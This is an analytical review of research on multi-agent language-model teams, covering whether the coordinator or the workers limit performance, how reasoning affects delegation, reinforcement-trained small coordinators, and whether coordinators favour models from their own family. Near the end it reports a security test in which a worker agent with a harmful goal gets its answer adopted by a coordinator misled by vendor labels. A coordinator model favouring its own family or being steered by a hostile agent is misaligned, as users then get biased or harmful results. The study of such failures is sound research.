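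If the pattern holds, a coordinator will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The amount a coordinator can read also limits the size of a team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses this limit as N × m ≤ W, where N workers each send m tokens to a coordinator that can hold W. A coordinator with room for 200,000 tokens can read 20 reports of 10,000 tokens each. To fit in more reports, it must leave out other text or the workers must write less. In Google's tests, centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed diminishing returns beyond five agents.

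### Swapping strong and weak models

Kim and colleagues' most direct test of which model should coordinate used the BrowseComp-Plus task. They put a stronger and a weaker model from each vendor in a centralised team and tried each as the coordinator, with the other model as the workers.

| Stronger and weaker model | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers | Strong model in both roles |
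|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 or 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than the reverse in all three model families, by 2, 5 and 5 points. These differences are smaller than their standard errors, which are about 6 or 7 points if each team attempted the benchmark's 100 tasks. Even if the arrangement made no difference, all three comparisons would favor the same arrangement a quarter of the time.

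Swapping the models also changes the number of strong agents. A team of one coordinator and three workers has three strong agents when the workers use the strong model, but only one when the coordinator does. The test therefore helps a developer who must choose between these two teams, but it doesn't show that a worker's ability matters more than a coordinator's. The higher-scoring team probably also costs more, since the workers do most of the reading.

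In an all-strong team of OpenAI models, replacing the coordinator with a weak model lowered performance by 13 points, and replacing all three workers with weak models lowered it by 15. With Google's models, the losses were 14 and 19 points. Weakening the three workers did slightly more damage in both families, but the loss per agent was larger for the coordinator, which favours putting capability there.

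Anthropic's models gave an odd result. The team with the weaker Sonnet 3.7 as coordinator scored 0.42, 31% better than the 0.32 that a chart in the paper gives for the all-strong team. Only the coordinator differs between these teams, so the comparison directly addresses the question, and at face value it means that a weaker coordinator improved the team. But the paper's appendix implies that the all-strong team scored 0.43, which would put it one point ahead. The two scores cannot both be right for the same team on the same test. Even a 10-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors on 100 tasks.

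The appendix lists 13 mixed teams, seven centralised and six decentralised. The centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points below their all-strong counterparts. Six of the seven appear to be the same teams as in the role swaps, so this average is not independent evidence against the Anthropic result. It also depends on which Anthropic baseline is right, and the shortfall drops to 9.4 points if the baseline is 0.32 rather than 0.43. The loss is sizeable either way, so a developer who can afford the strong model throughout can generally expect a mixed hierarchy to do worse on this benchmark.

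The seventh centralised team, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers, had no weak member but scored 0.17, the lowest of all 13 teams. Some of the loss in mixed teams may therefore come from combining different models rather than from the weaker model's limitations. A coordinator might, for example, write briefs that better suit models from its own family. One team is too little evidence to settle this, and the researchers did not tune their prompts for particular models.

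Mixing strong and weak models did much less harm without a coordinator. The six decentralised mixed teams averaged 2.0 points above their all-strong counterparts. Two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano scored 0.56 as peers, and one GPT-5 with two GPT-5 nanos scored 0.51. In a hierarchy, the same two models scored 0.19 and 0.21. Even the all-GPT-5 team did worse with a coordinator, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.50 as peers. For OpenAI's models on this benchmark, whether a team had a coordinator mattered far more than which model coordinated.

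"Strong" and "weak" are also relative to each vendor. The weak GPT-5 nano scores 59 on the capability index the researchers used and the strong Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55, yet both mixed Anthropic teams did far better than both mixed OpenAI teams. A general ranking of models is evidently a poor predictor of how well they will work together in a hierarchy.

The type of task may explain why strong workers helped. BrowseComp-Plus depends on finding and reading the right pages, and a coordinator can't use evidence its workers never found. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that a stronger executor helped most with questions about financial documents. However, work with small open models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, suggests that planning limits performance.

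### How far a coordinator contains errors

A coordinator that stops mistakes from spreading might be worth having even if it doesn't raise the average score. In Google's summary of the experiment, Kim and colleagues describe layout as a safety feature. They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because the coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the result. The errors were ordinary mistakes of fact and reasoning, and the experiment did not measure stereotypes or self-preference.

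In the full paper, Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often.

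The paper also defines a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for centralised teams. By this measure, a coordinator reduces failures compared with agents that never communicate, but only to about the rate of one agent working alone.

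The trace-level measure also did little to predict performance. Once the regression accounted for the other measures of coordination, neither trace-level amplification (p = 0.658) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332) had a significant effect, though its combination with the single-agent baseline did (p = 0.022). The full regression explained 37% of the variation in performance across held-out configurations, while a much simpler one using only general capability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%.

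The better evidence for checking comes from the rates of two kinds of mistake. The baseline failed to take account of earlier information at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 24.1% for independent agents. Self-contradictions fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% in the baseline to 9.1% with a coordinator. A coordinator can detect both kinds of mistake by comparing its workers' reports. But if the coordinator itself told all four cargo-bike workers to document rising demand, their reports might all agree, and comparing them would not reveal a mistake.

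Banu gives a simple bound on how much a checking coordinator, or hub, can help. Suppose n workers each do a different part of a task, each errs with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. (Unlike the voters in the earlier example, these workers cannot outvote a mistake.) The team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. Errors therefore grow by a factor of at most n compared with one worker. If the hub catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to

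n × (1 − d).

With three workers that each err 10% of the time, an unchecked team fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A hub that catches half the errors reduces the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43.

Banu compares the bound with Google's 17.2 and 4.4 but wrongly treats them as task-level ratios. The independent teams had three agents, so the bound would limit their amplification to 3. Banu does warn against using the figures to estimate d. Doing so would imply that Google's coordinators caught about three-quarters of all errors, which the experiment doesn't support.

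The bound assumes that workers err independently and that the hub catches the same share of errors in every part. A hub that runs on the same model as its workers, as in Google's main comparison, may miss the mistakes it would have made itself. The same problem arises in Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run shop.

The bound also leaves out the hub's own errors, which add to the total just as the coordinator's did in the voting example. If the hub misframes or garbles 10% of tasks, the team in Banu's example fails 22.8% of the time, so the hub's mistakes cancel about two-thirds of the benefit of its checking. At 15%, the team fails as often as it would with no hub, assuming the workers would otherwise have received a sound division of the task. A stronger coordinator could help by catching more errors or by making fewer, but Google's experiment did not measure either rate separately.

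## Small open models on GAIA: evidence that planning is the limit

When Kim and colleagues swapped the roles, strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one. Studies of small open models suggest the opposite. Most use GAIA, whose questions take several steps of searching, reading files or calculating. One question, for example, includes a spreadsheet of coloured land plots and asks whether a round trip can visit every green plot exactly once. The validation set has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty.

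In *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026) had one model play every role in turn. A fuller version of the work, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, separated the roles so that the coordinator and its workers could differ in size. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family and range from 1.7 billion (1.7B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

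### One coordinator and its workers

The coordinator can call a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. Each worker gets a short description of its subtask and sends back a single reply. At each step, the coordinator sees the original question, its initial plan and a brief record of each completed action, rather than the whole exchange. This keeps its input short, and an 8B team took 14.9 seconds per GAIA question, compared with 52.8 seconds for a single 8B agent using the tools directly.

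The experiments turned explicit reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts, on or off separately for the coordinator and the workers. With reasoning on in an 8B coordinator, the team scored 23.0% with either 1.7B or 8B workers and 23.6% with 32B workers. On 165 questions, that is 38, 38 and 39 correct answers, so the team got only one more question right with workers almost 19 times as large. Worker size mattered more when the coordinator's reasoning was off.

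When Żywot and colleagues removed the web searcher from the all-8B team, its score fell from 23.0% to 13.3%, and without the file reader it fell to 16.4%. The team still needed these workers, but a 1.7B model apparently searched about as well as a 32B one. In this sense, they call such systems planner-limited. A small worker can answer a precise question, but even a large worker's good answer is no use if the coordinator asked the wrong question. A coordinator that doesn't reason probably writes vaguer requests, which a larger worker can partly make up for.

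The stronger evidence that the coordinator is the limit comes from changing the coordinator. The team's performance depended more on the coordinator's capacity than on the workers', and turning on the coordinator's reasoning helped most, even more than making the coordinator larger. Reasoning in the workers helped little or did harm. Equal scores across worker sizes are weaker evidence, because every worker uses the same search engine, which could be limiting all of them.

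The transcripts suggest why. One question asks what a character says in a linked video. Without reasoning, the 8B coordinator called a video tool that did not exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With reasoning, it recognised that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Another question asks which shop has the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. The coordinator read the file correctly with and without reasoning, but it worked out beforehand what to calculate only when it reasoned. These are failures to stop and check, and a larger model that acts immediately can still make them. Reasoning in the coordinator also roughly halved the number of turns, so it added only 0.6 seconds to the average question. Reasoning in the workers added 6.1 seconds because it lengthened every call without reducing the number of calls.

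Reasoning can also slant the coordinator's brief. Żywot and colleagues describe cases in which the coordinator reasoned its way to a belief and then wrote a search query to confirm it, while the same model without reasoning asked a neutral question and got the answer. In an example from the first version of the study, with a 4B model in every role, the question was which character a Polish actor had played in the series *Magda M.* Without reasoning, the model identified the actor, searched for his role and answered correctly. With reasoning, it ran seven searches, one of them for "Richard Lewis played Magda M.", and answered "Richard". Because the slant was in the coordinator's query, a better search worker would have looked for Richard Lewis too.

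Results from the first version also cast doubt on any general rule about reasoning. Turning on reasoning for planning alone raised the 8B model's score from 10.3% to 12.7% but lowered the 32B model's from 25.5% to 20.6%. Without reasoning, replacing the 8B model with the 32B model in every role added 15 points. The full version gave the 8B team a file reader and a different form of memory, among other changes, and scored 23.0% with reasoning in the coordinator, up from 12.7%. The program around the models therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of the workers.

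In the first version, the teams made fewer tool calls in total on the hardest questions than on the medium ones. Żywot and colleagues suggest that planning had broken down before the tools came into use, but the lower total is weaker evidence of this than it seems. GAIA has 86 medium questions and only 26 of the hardest, so the total would fall even if every question took the same number of calls.

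### AOrchestra: changing the coordinator or the workers

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, used the same 165 questions with much stronger models. Their coordinator creates each worker as it is needed by filling in four fields:

- The instruction sets the worker's objective and what counts as success.
- The context holds the earlier findings that the worker needs.
- The tools are the ones it may use.
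- The model is the one that runs it.

For the cargo-bike report, the coordinator might tell a worker to find the prices of five competing bikes. It would give the worker the names an earlier worker found, let it search the web and run it on a cheap model. The coordinator can only delegate or finish. It can delegate up to ten times, and each worker can take up to 50 steps.

Ruan and colleagues tested the context field on 50 questions. They report 96% accuracy when the coordinator selected the context, 86% when workers got only the instruction, and 84% when workers got everything the coordinator had. Their scores by difficulty level imply totals of 92%, 84% and 84% instead. Selecting the context seems to help in both sets of figures, though the advantage may be only four questions. Selection also gives the coordinator another chance to slant a brief.

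The main results vary one role at a time.

| Coordinator | Workers | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.52% | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | 67.27% | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.61% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.97% | $0.36 |
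| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.48% | $0.68 |

Replacing the Gemini coordinator with Qwen3-8B lowered the team's score by 23 points, or 38 questions, far too many to be chance. The team still beat Gemini 3 Flash working alone in a simple loop (49.09%), but it cost about five times as much.

This supports the view that planning is the limit, but the workers mattered too. With Gemini 3 Flash always coordinating, the score varied by 19 points depending on the workers. Even the lowest-scoring worker, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far more capable than Qwen3-8B, so the coordinator comparison covers a much wider gap in ability, but its effect is only slightly larger.

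Some of the difference between workers may come from how well they suit the coordinator. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored about 5 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash in the simple loop, but 13 and 8 points lower under a Gemini coordinator. Gemini may write briefs that suit Gemini workers, a possibility already raised by results from one of Google's mixed teams. The simple loop may also have understated the ability of Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 66.06% alone in OpenHands, a more elaborate agent program.

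To train the small coordinator, Ruan and colleagues recorded about 2,000 runs with Gemini 3 Flash coordinating and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate its decisions. This recovered 19 of the 38 lost questions. The trained coordinator also made 56% more attempts and nearly doubled the cost, so some of the gain came from doing more work. A coordinator trained this way could also learn its teacher's biases, which the experiment did not examine. ToolOrchestra and the Conductor train small coordinators by reinforcement learning instead. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for its non-reasoning mode, and there is no result for the untrained model with reasoning on. Going by the Qwen3 grid, turning reasoning on might have recovered part of the loss without any training.

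### Which models coordinate well

AOrchestra compares only two models as coordinator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried about two dozen, always with the same seven workers running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They wrote 679 tasks with checkpoints, which are intermediate results the team has to reach. They counted a task as a success only if the team got every checkpoint right.

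| Coordinator | Tasks completed | Checkpoints correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.1% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 31.6% |

The workers never change, so the coordinator accounts for the full 37-point range. A coordinator's general ability does not predict its rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as the more expensive Pro, and GPT-5 came near the bottom. The two measures also rank the coordinators differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most checkpoints right but completed no more tasks than the much weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

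Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results of models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to too much reasoning. When they switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its share of correct checkpoints rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Qwen3-Max's share also rose, to 41.3%, when they turned its reasoning off. They argue that a model's own reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports.

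The scoring may contribute, because a task fails if one checkpoint is missing, even when the final result is right. A coordinator that works something out and skips the expected step can therefore fail the whole task. Zhu and colleagues also kept only tasks whose checkpoints two modest models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o mini, could derive from the evidence supplied. This makes the steps fairly easy, so strong reasoning has little chance to help.

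In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that reasoning models delegate badly. They trained coordinators that write the entire plan before any worker starts. A 7B model tuned to follow instructions became a better coordinator than a 20B reasoning model. The reasoning model tended to solve the problem itself and then pass it to a single worker, even though that worker, GPT-OSS-120B, was better at solving it. The instruction-tuned model usually created three workers.

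Ke and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a coordinator, without training it for the role, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It scored 25.9%, compared with 46.4% for one search agent working alone and 49.0% for the trained 7B coordinator. The results show that a small model can learn to direct a much larger one, but not that the 7B model is the better coordinator in general, because it was trained on HotpotQA's training questions.

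Zhu and colleagues had people assign blame for failures in four systems coordinated by GPT-4o, and 67.7% of the blame went to the coordinator. That figure doesn't measure how many failures a better coordinator would prevent. It may also be too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because a coordinator that tries to recover from a worker's mistake has to do extra planning, and it can fail at that too.

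Their paper goes on to describe coordination by analogy with physics. It measures the coordinator's uncertainty about which worker to call next as entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of calling worker i. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 bits when all seven workers are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues model its course over time t as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

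The first term is a fading oscillation, which stands for the coordinator trying out approaches and settling on one. The second grows slowly and stands for the burden of accumulated text. The curve fits the data closely, but it has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the physics. Calls spread more evenly over the workers in later steps, which could reflect growing confusion or different tasks needing different workers by then. The measured differences between coordinators don't depend on the analogy.

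### Why the findings conflict

Noise probably explains part of the conflict with Google's result. The small differences in Google's role swaps were within chance, but AOrchestra's 23-point loss was not. The experiments also tested different things, since Google's swaps compared having one strong coordinator with having three strong workers, while AOrchestra changed only the coordinator.

The range of ability also matters. The weak coordinators Google tested, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could probably write a usable brief, while Qwen3-8B may often fail to. If coordination requires little more than a minimum level of ability, performance will drop when a very small model replaces a good coordinator, but not when a fairly good one does. The near-tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fits this, but GPT-5's poor showing does not, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

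Reasoning helped the 8B coordinator but hurt GPT-5. A small model may need reasoning to avoid obvious mistakes, while a large one may avoid them without it and use the extra reasoning to do the workers' job. The drop for the 32B model in the first version of the GAIA study is consistent with this explanation. But the studies also differ in their tasks and scoring, and no experiment here varied reasoning across a full range of coordinator sizes with everything else fixed.

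The division of work seems to best explain why the choice of worker matters more in some teams than in others. In the Qwen3 teams, where each worker gives one reply and the coordinator makes every decision between replies, worker size made almost no difference. AOrchestra lets a worker take 50 steps, and the choice of worker changed the score by 19 points. Google's workers also take several steps each, so their decisions affect the result more. If this explanation is right, "planner-limited" describes teams whose workers have little to decide.

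The type of task also makes planning matter more on GAIA. Google's role swaps used BrowseComp-Plus, where results depend mostly on how well the workers search. GAIA mixes searching with files, calculation and awkwardly worded instructions, so choosing the next step is harder.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would combine three coordinator sizes with three worker sizes, all from one model family, turn the coordinator's reasoning on or off, limit workers to one reply or let them take many steps, and test each combination on both GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus. All 72 resulting configurations would have the same number of workers and the same token budget. If division of labour is the cause, worker size will matter only when workers can take many steps. If a minimum level of ability is the cause, the benefit of a larger coordinator will level off in every condition. If reasoning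 has an effect, larger workers will help less when the coordinator reasons. If task type has an effect, results will differ between the two benchmarks.

GAIA's validation set, with 165 questions, is too small to reliably detect a five-point difference between two teams. If the teams disagree on a fifth of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 625 questions. A much smaller first experiment would be to rerun AOrchestra's untrained Qwen3-8B coordinator with reasoning switched on. The gap there is 23 points, so 165 questions would be enough to tell whether reasoning closes most of it.

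## ToolOrchestra and the Conductor: small models trained to direct stronger ones

Ruan and colleagues trained a small coordinator to imitate a stronger one, which recovered half of the questions that their team of models had lost by using the small coordinator. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model to imitate. The small model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices made in the better attempts more likely. Two projects from late 2025 used this method to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to coordinate GPT-5 and competing models. One of them also counted which workers different trained and untrained coordinators chose, and these counts can be used to examine whether coordinators favour models from their own family.

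### How ToolOrchestra trains a coordinator

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025), from Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, trains a coordinator called Orchestrator-8B, starting from Qwen3-8B. In each of up to 50 turns, the coordinator reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. Some tools are ordinary, such as web search and a program that runs code. Others are language models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and several models specialised in mathematics or code. Every tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs in the same format, so the coordinator calls GPT-5 in much the same way as it runs a search.

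Su and colleagues produced each model's description by running the model on ten training tasks and having another language model describe its strengths and weaknesses. The description of Qwen3-32B, for instance, lists biology as a strength and chemical nomenclature as a weakness. During training, they varied which tools were available and what each one cost, so that the coordinator would learn to read the descriptions and prices instead of memorising one good worker.

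The reward combines correctness, cost, time and the user's preferences. For each attempt, a program records how often the coordinator called each tool, whether the answer was right, and how much money and time the attempt took. Money and time count as negative numbers, so spending less gives a higher value. The program then rescales each quantity across all attempts at the same task:

m = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

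Each quantity also has a weight p between 0 and 1, which expresses how much the user cares about it. With n tools, plus correctness, cost and time, the reward for an attempt that solves the task is

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙ₊₃mₙ₊₃.

An attempt that fails gets R = 0.

Suppose the coordinator tries one question three times, and the weights are 1 for correctness, 0.4 for cost and 0.2 for time.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Time | Calls to GPT-5 | Reward | Reward if the user also prefers GPT-5 |
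|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | $0.30 | 20 min | 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | Right | $0.09 | 8 min | 1 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| C | Wrong | $0.02 | 4 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attempt B's cost rescales to (0.30 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.75. Its time also rescales to 0.75, so its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.45. Training compares each reward with the three attempts' average of 0.82. It therefore reinforces B strongly and A slightly, and discourages C, whose wrong answer earned nothing despite its low cost.

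The last column adds a weight of 1 for calls to GPT-5, which puts A ahead of B. The formula rewards every extra call to a preferred model, whether or not the call helped. Some users need such a preference. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential files who wants the coordinator to use local search and models on the company's own server. But the weights also let a designer write a bias towards certain workers directly into the reward.

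If all the attempts at a question are right, the correctness term drops out because its highest and lowest values are equal. The coordinator therefore learns only about cost, time and preferences from easy questions.

### Scores and costs in late 2025

Su and colleagues used three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very hard academic questions, FRAMES has 824 questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench tests customer service with tools. The costs and times below are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

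| Coordinator | Available tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ | 13.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5¢ | 25.6 min |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ | 2.2 min |
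| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ | 8.2 min |

Orchestrator-8B scored 2 to 3 points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. The saving is far more impressive than the accuracy gain. On FRAMES, the gain is only about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7 in their own setup, so Orchestrator-8B beat their GPT-5 run but not OpenAI's published result.

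Most of the small model's score came from its access to stronger models. Untrained Qwen3-8B rose from 4.7 to 30.6 on HLE once it could call other models. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds, so it mainly taught the model to get similar help for less money. GPT-5, by contrast, lost 14 points when it could delegate, partly because of the workers it chose.

The advantage also depends on the workers. When Su and colleagues replaced the workers with models that Orchestrator-8B had not seen in training, it still beat every untrained coordinator, but its HLE score fell to 22.0. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran ToolOrchestra as a comparison on 13 benchmarks. It averaged 44.0%, while an untrained 7B coordinator in the same experiment averaged 48.1%. Either ToolOrchestra's training transfers poorly to other tasks and workers, or the rerun's setup put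 it at a disadvantage.

### The Conductor

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a 7B model trained at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Conductor writes the whole plan before any worker starts, whereas ToolOrchestra decides one step at a time. The plan has up to five steps, each with an instruction in ordinary language, the number identifying the assigned worker, and a list of the earlier results the worker may read. The last worker's output becomes the final answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor instructed one model to devise an efficient algorithm and a second, which could read the first model's answer, to implement it in Python.

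The Conductor's reward is simpler than ToolOrchestra's and doesn't include cost. A plan that the program can't parse earns 0, a parseable plan with a wrong answer earns 0.5, and a right answer earns 1. Training used 960 problems and two graphics processors.

The Conductor averaged 77.3 over seven benchmarks when its workers could reason at length, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single worker. Its lead was much larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers and minimal reasoning. On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, for example, the Conductor led the best worker by 20 points with these limits and by 2.5 points without them. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it led by 6.8 points with the limits and by 1.0 point without them. Much of the Conductor's benefit may therefore come from extra reasoning, which strong workers can do themselves when allowed to.

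A 3B Conductor learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the 7B one, settling on the three most powerful models. The 7B version still scored higher, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its better instructions. If they are right, even a very small model can learn which workers to choose, and a larger coordinator helps by writing them better instructions.

In one of two further rounds of training, the Conductor could use only a random selection of workers for each question, so it learned to work without the ones it usually chose. Using only open models, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, and its performance did not drop when it had only the closed models.

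In the other round, the Conductor could name itself as a worker. It then received its own plan and the result, and either accepted the result or wrote a new plan. On the 148 tasks in the hard subset of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this raised its score from 37.8 to 40.0, or about three more tasks. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on this benchmark, and in the second plan the Conductor moved work to Claude and Gemini. Seeing results thus lets a coordinator correct a poor choice of worker, which it can't do if it writes the whole plan in advance.

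### Which workers untrained coordinators choose

Su and colleagues began with a pilot. They gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B four models to call and 300 HLE problems, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5 mini in 98%.

They then counted the calls made by seven coordinators across the three benchmarks. The table gives the average number per task. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from these counts and cover only calls to language models, not searches or code.

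| Coordinator | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-Math, 72B and 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Share to GPT-5 | Share to own family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 86% | none on offer |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 61% | 25% |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 4% |
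| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 21% | 57% |
| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 33% | 33% |

Two of the six untrained coordinators favoured their own family. GPT-5 sent nearly all its calls to OpenAI's models, which were two of the seven available. Llama 3.3 70B sent more than half of its calls to another copy of itself, which was one of the seven. The two Qwen coordinators sent only about a quarter of their calls to Qwen models, although these made up four of the seven.

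Four coordinators (Claude Opus 4.1, both Qwen models and Llama-Nemotron-49B) relied heavily on GPT-5 despite the instruction to keep costs low. Opus relied on it most, and its team was also the most expensive. Opus had no Claude model to call, so its results can't show whether it would have favoured one.

(The paper's introduction calls overuse of one's relatives "self-enhancement bias". Its appendix swaps the labels and uses this term for Qwen3-8B's reliance on GPT-5, a model from a different company. The introduction's usage fits the data.)

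### Self-preference or reasonable reliance

A coordinator that mostly calls models from its own family isn't necessarily biased. In the pilot, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were probably the two strongest of the four models, so an impartial coordinator might also have given them 98% of the work. Ability doesn't explain why GPT-5 called GPT-5 mini twice as often as itself, since this appears to have hurt its results. But GPT-5 mini is cheap, and GPT-5 may simply have given too much weight to the instruction about cost.

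Llama 3.3 70B is a better candidate for real self-preference. Without tools it scored 3.8 on HLE, compared with GPT-5's 23.4, yet it called itself far more often than it called GPT-5. Its team scored lowest of the six on all three benchmarks. Price could still explain its choices, because Llama cost less than a tenth as much per question.

Calling GPT-5 helped Qwen3-8B score far above what it could reach alone, but before training it called GPT-5 more often than it needed to. After training, it made about a quarter as many of these calls and scored higher.

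The vendor ratios in DecisionBench are measured against chance, so they leave the same doubt. But Gao and colleagues also found that when coordinators delegated to another vendor's models, they sent a disproportionate share of the work to Anthropic's and Google's. Coordinators evidently share some preferences, which could reflect real differences in model quality.

Changing the name a worker displays while keeping the model behind it would separate the two explanations. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B can call two workers, named "GPT-5" and "Llama 3.3 70B", but both are actually GPT-5. Any difference in how often it calls them must come from the name. Researchers could also do the reverse and put the two real models behind neutral names, such as "Worker 1" and "Worker 2". Any difference that lasts must then come from what the workers do. The first call needs separate analysis, because after it the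 coordinator has received some of the worker's output. Prices should also be equal, or a coordinator may choose a related model because it is cheaper.

Even then, a coordinator might favour the name of a model from its own family because it knows from training that the model is reliable, which is a sensible use of reputation. It shows self-preference only if it favours that name more strongly than an equally reputable rival's. The experiment therefore needs several coordinators from different families, all given the same set of names.

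In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed names in this way as part of a security test. In each task, one of four workers had a harmful goal and the other three were on the user's side. The coordinator obtained the harmful worker's answer in 25.9% of tasks when it saw the workers' true family relationships, and in 74.6% when the family labels were reversed. Names clearly mattered, but this doesn't prove that coordinators prefer their own family, because in the paper's examples the set of workers changes along with the label. In one example, the harmful worker gains responsibility when it appears to come from another family.

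Mao and colleagues also found that, in groups of mixed families, the worker that really came from the coordinator's own family got about 20 percentage points more tasks than an even split would give it. But corrections from the same family were less effective, which is the opposite of what simple favouritism would produce. The coordinator still preferred the bad answer in 24.0% of tasks after a same-family correction, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. Hiding the names was the most consistent of the three remedies they tried. Proving to the coordinator that the names were genuine made the final harm worse, perhaps because it trusted the names more.

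### Judging one's own work

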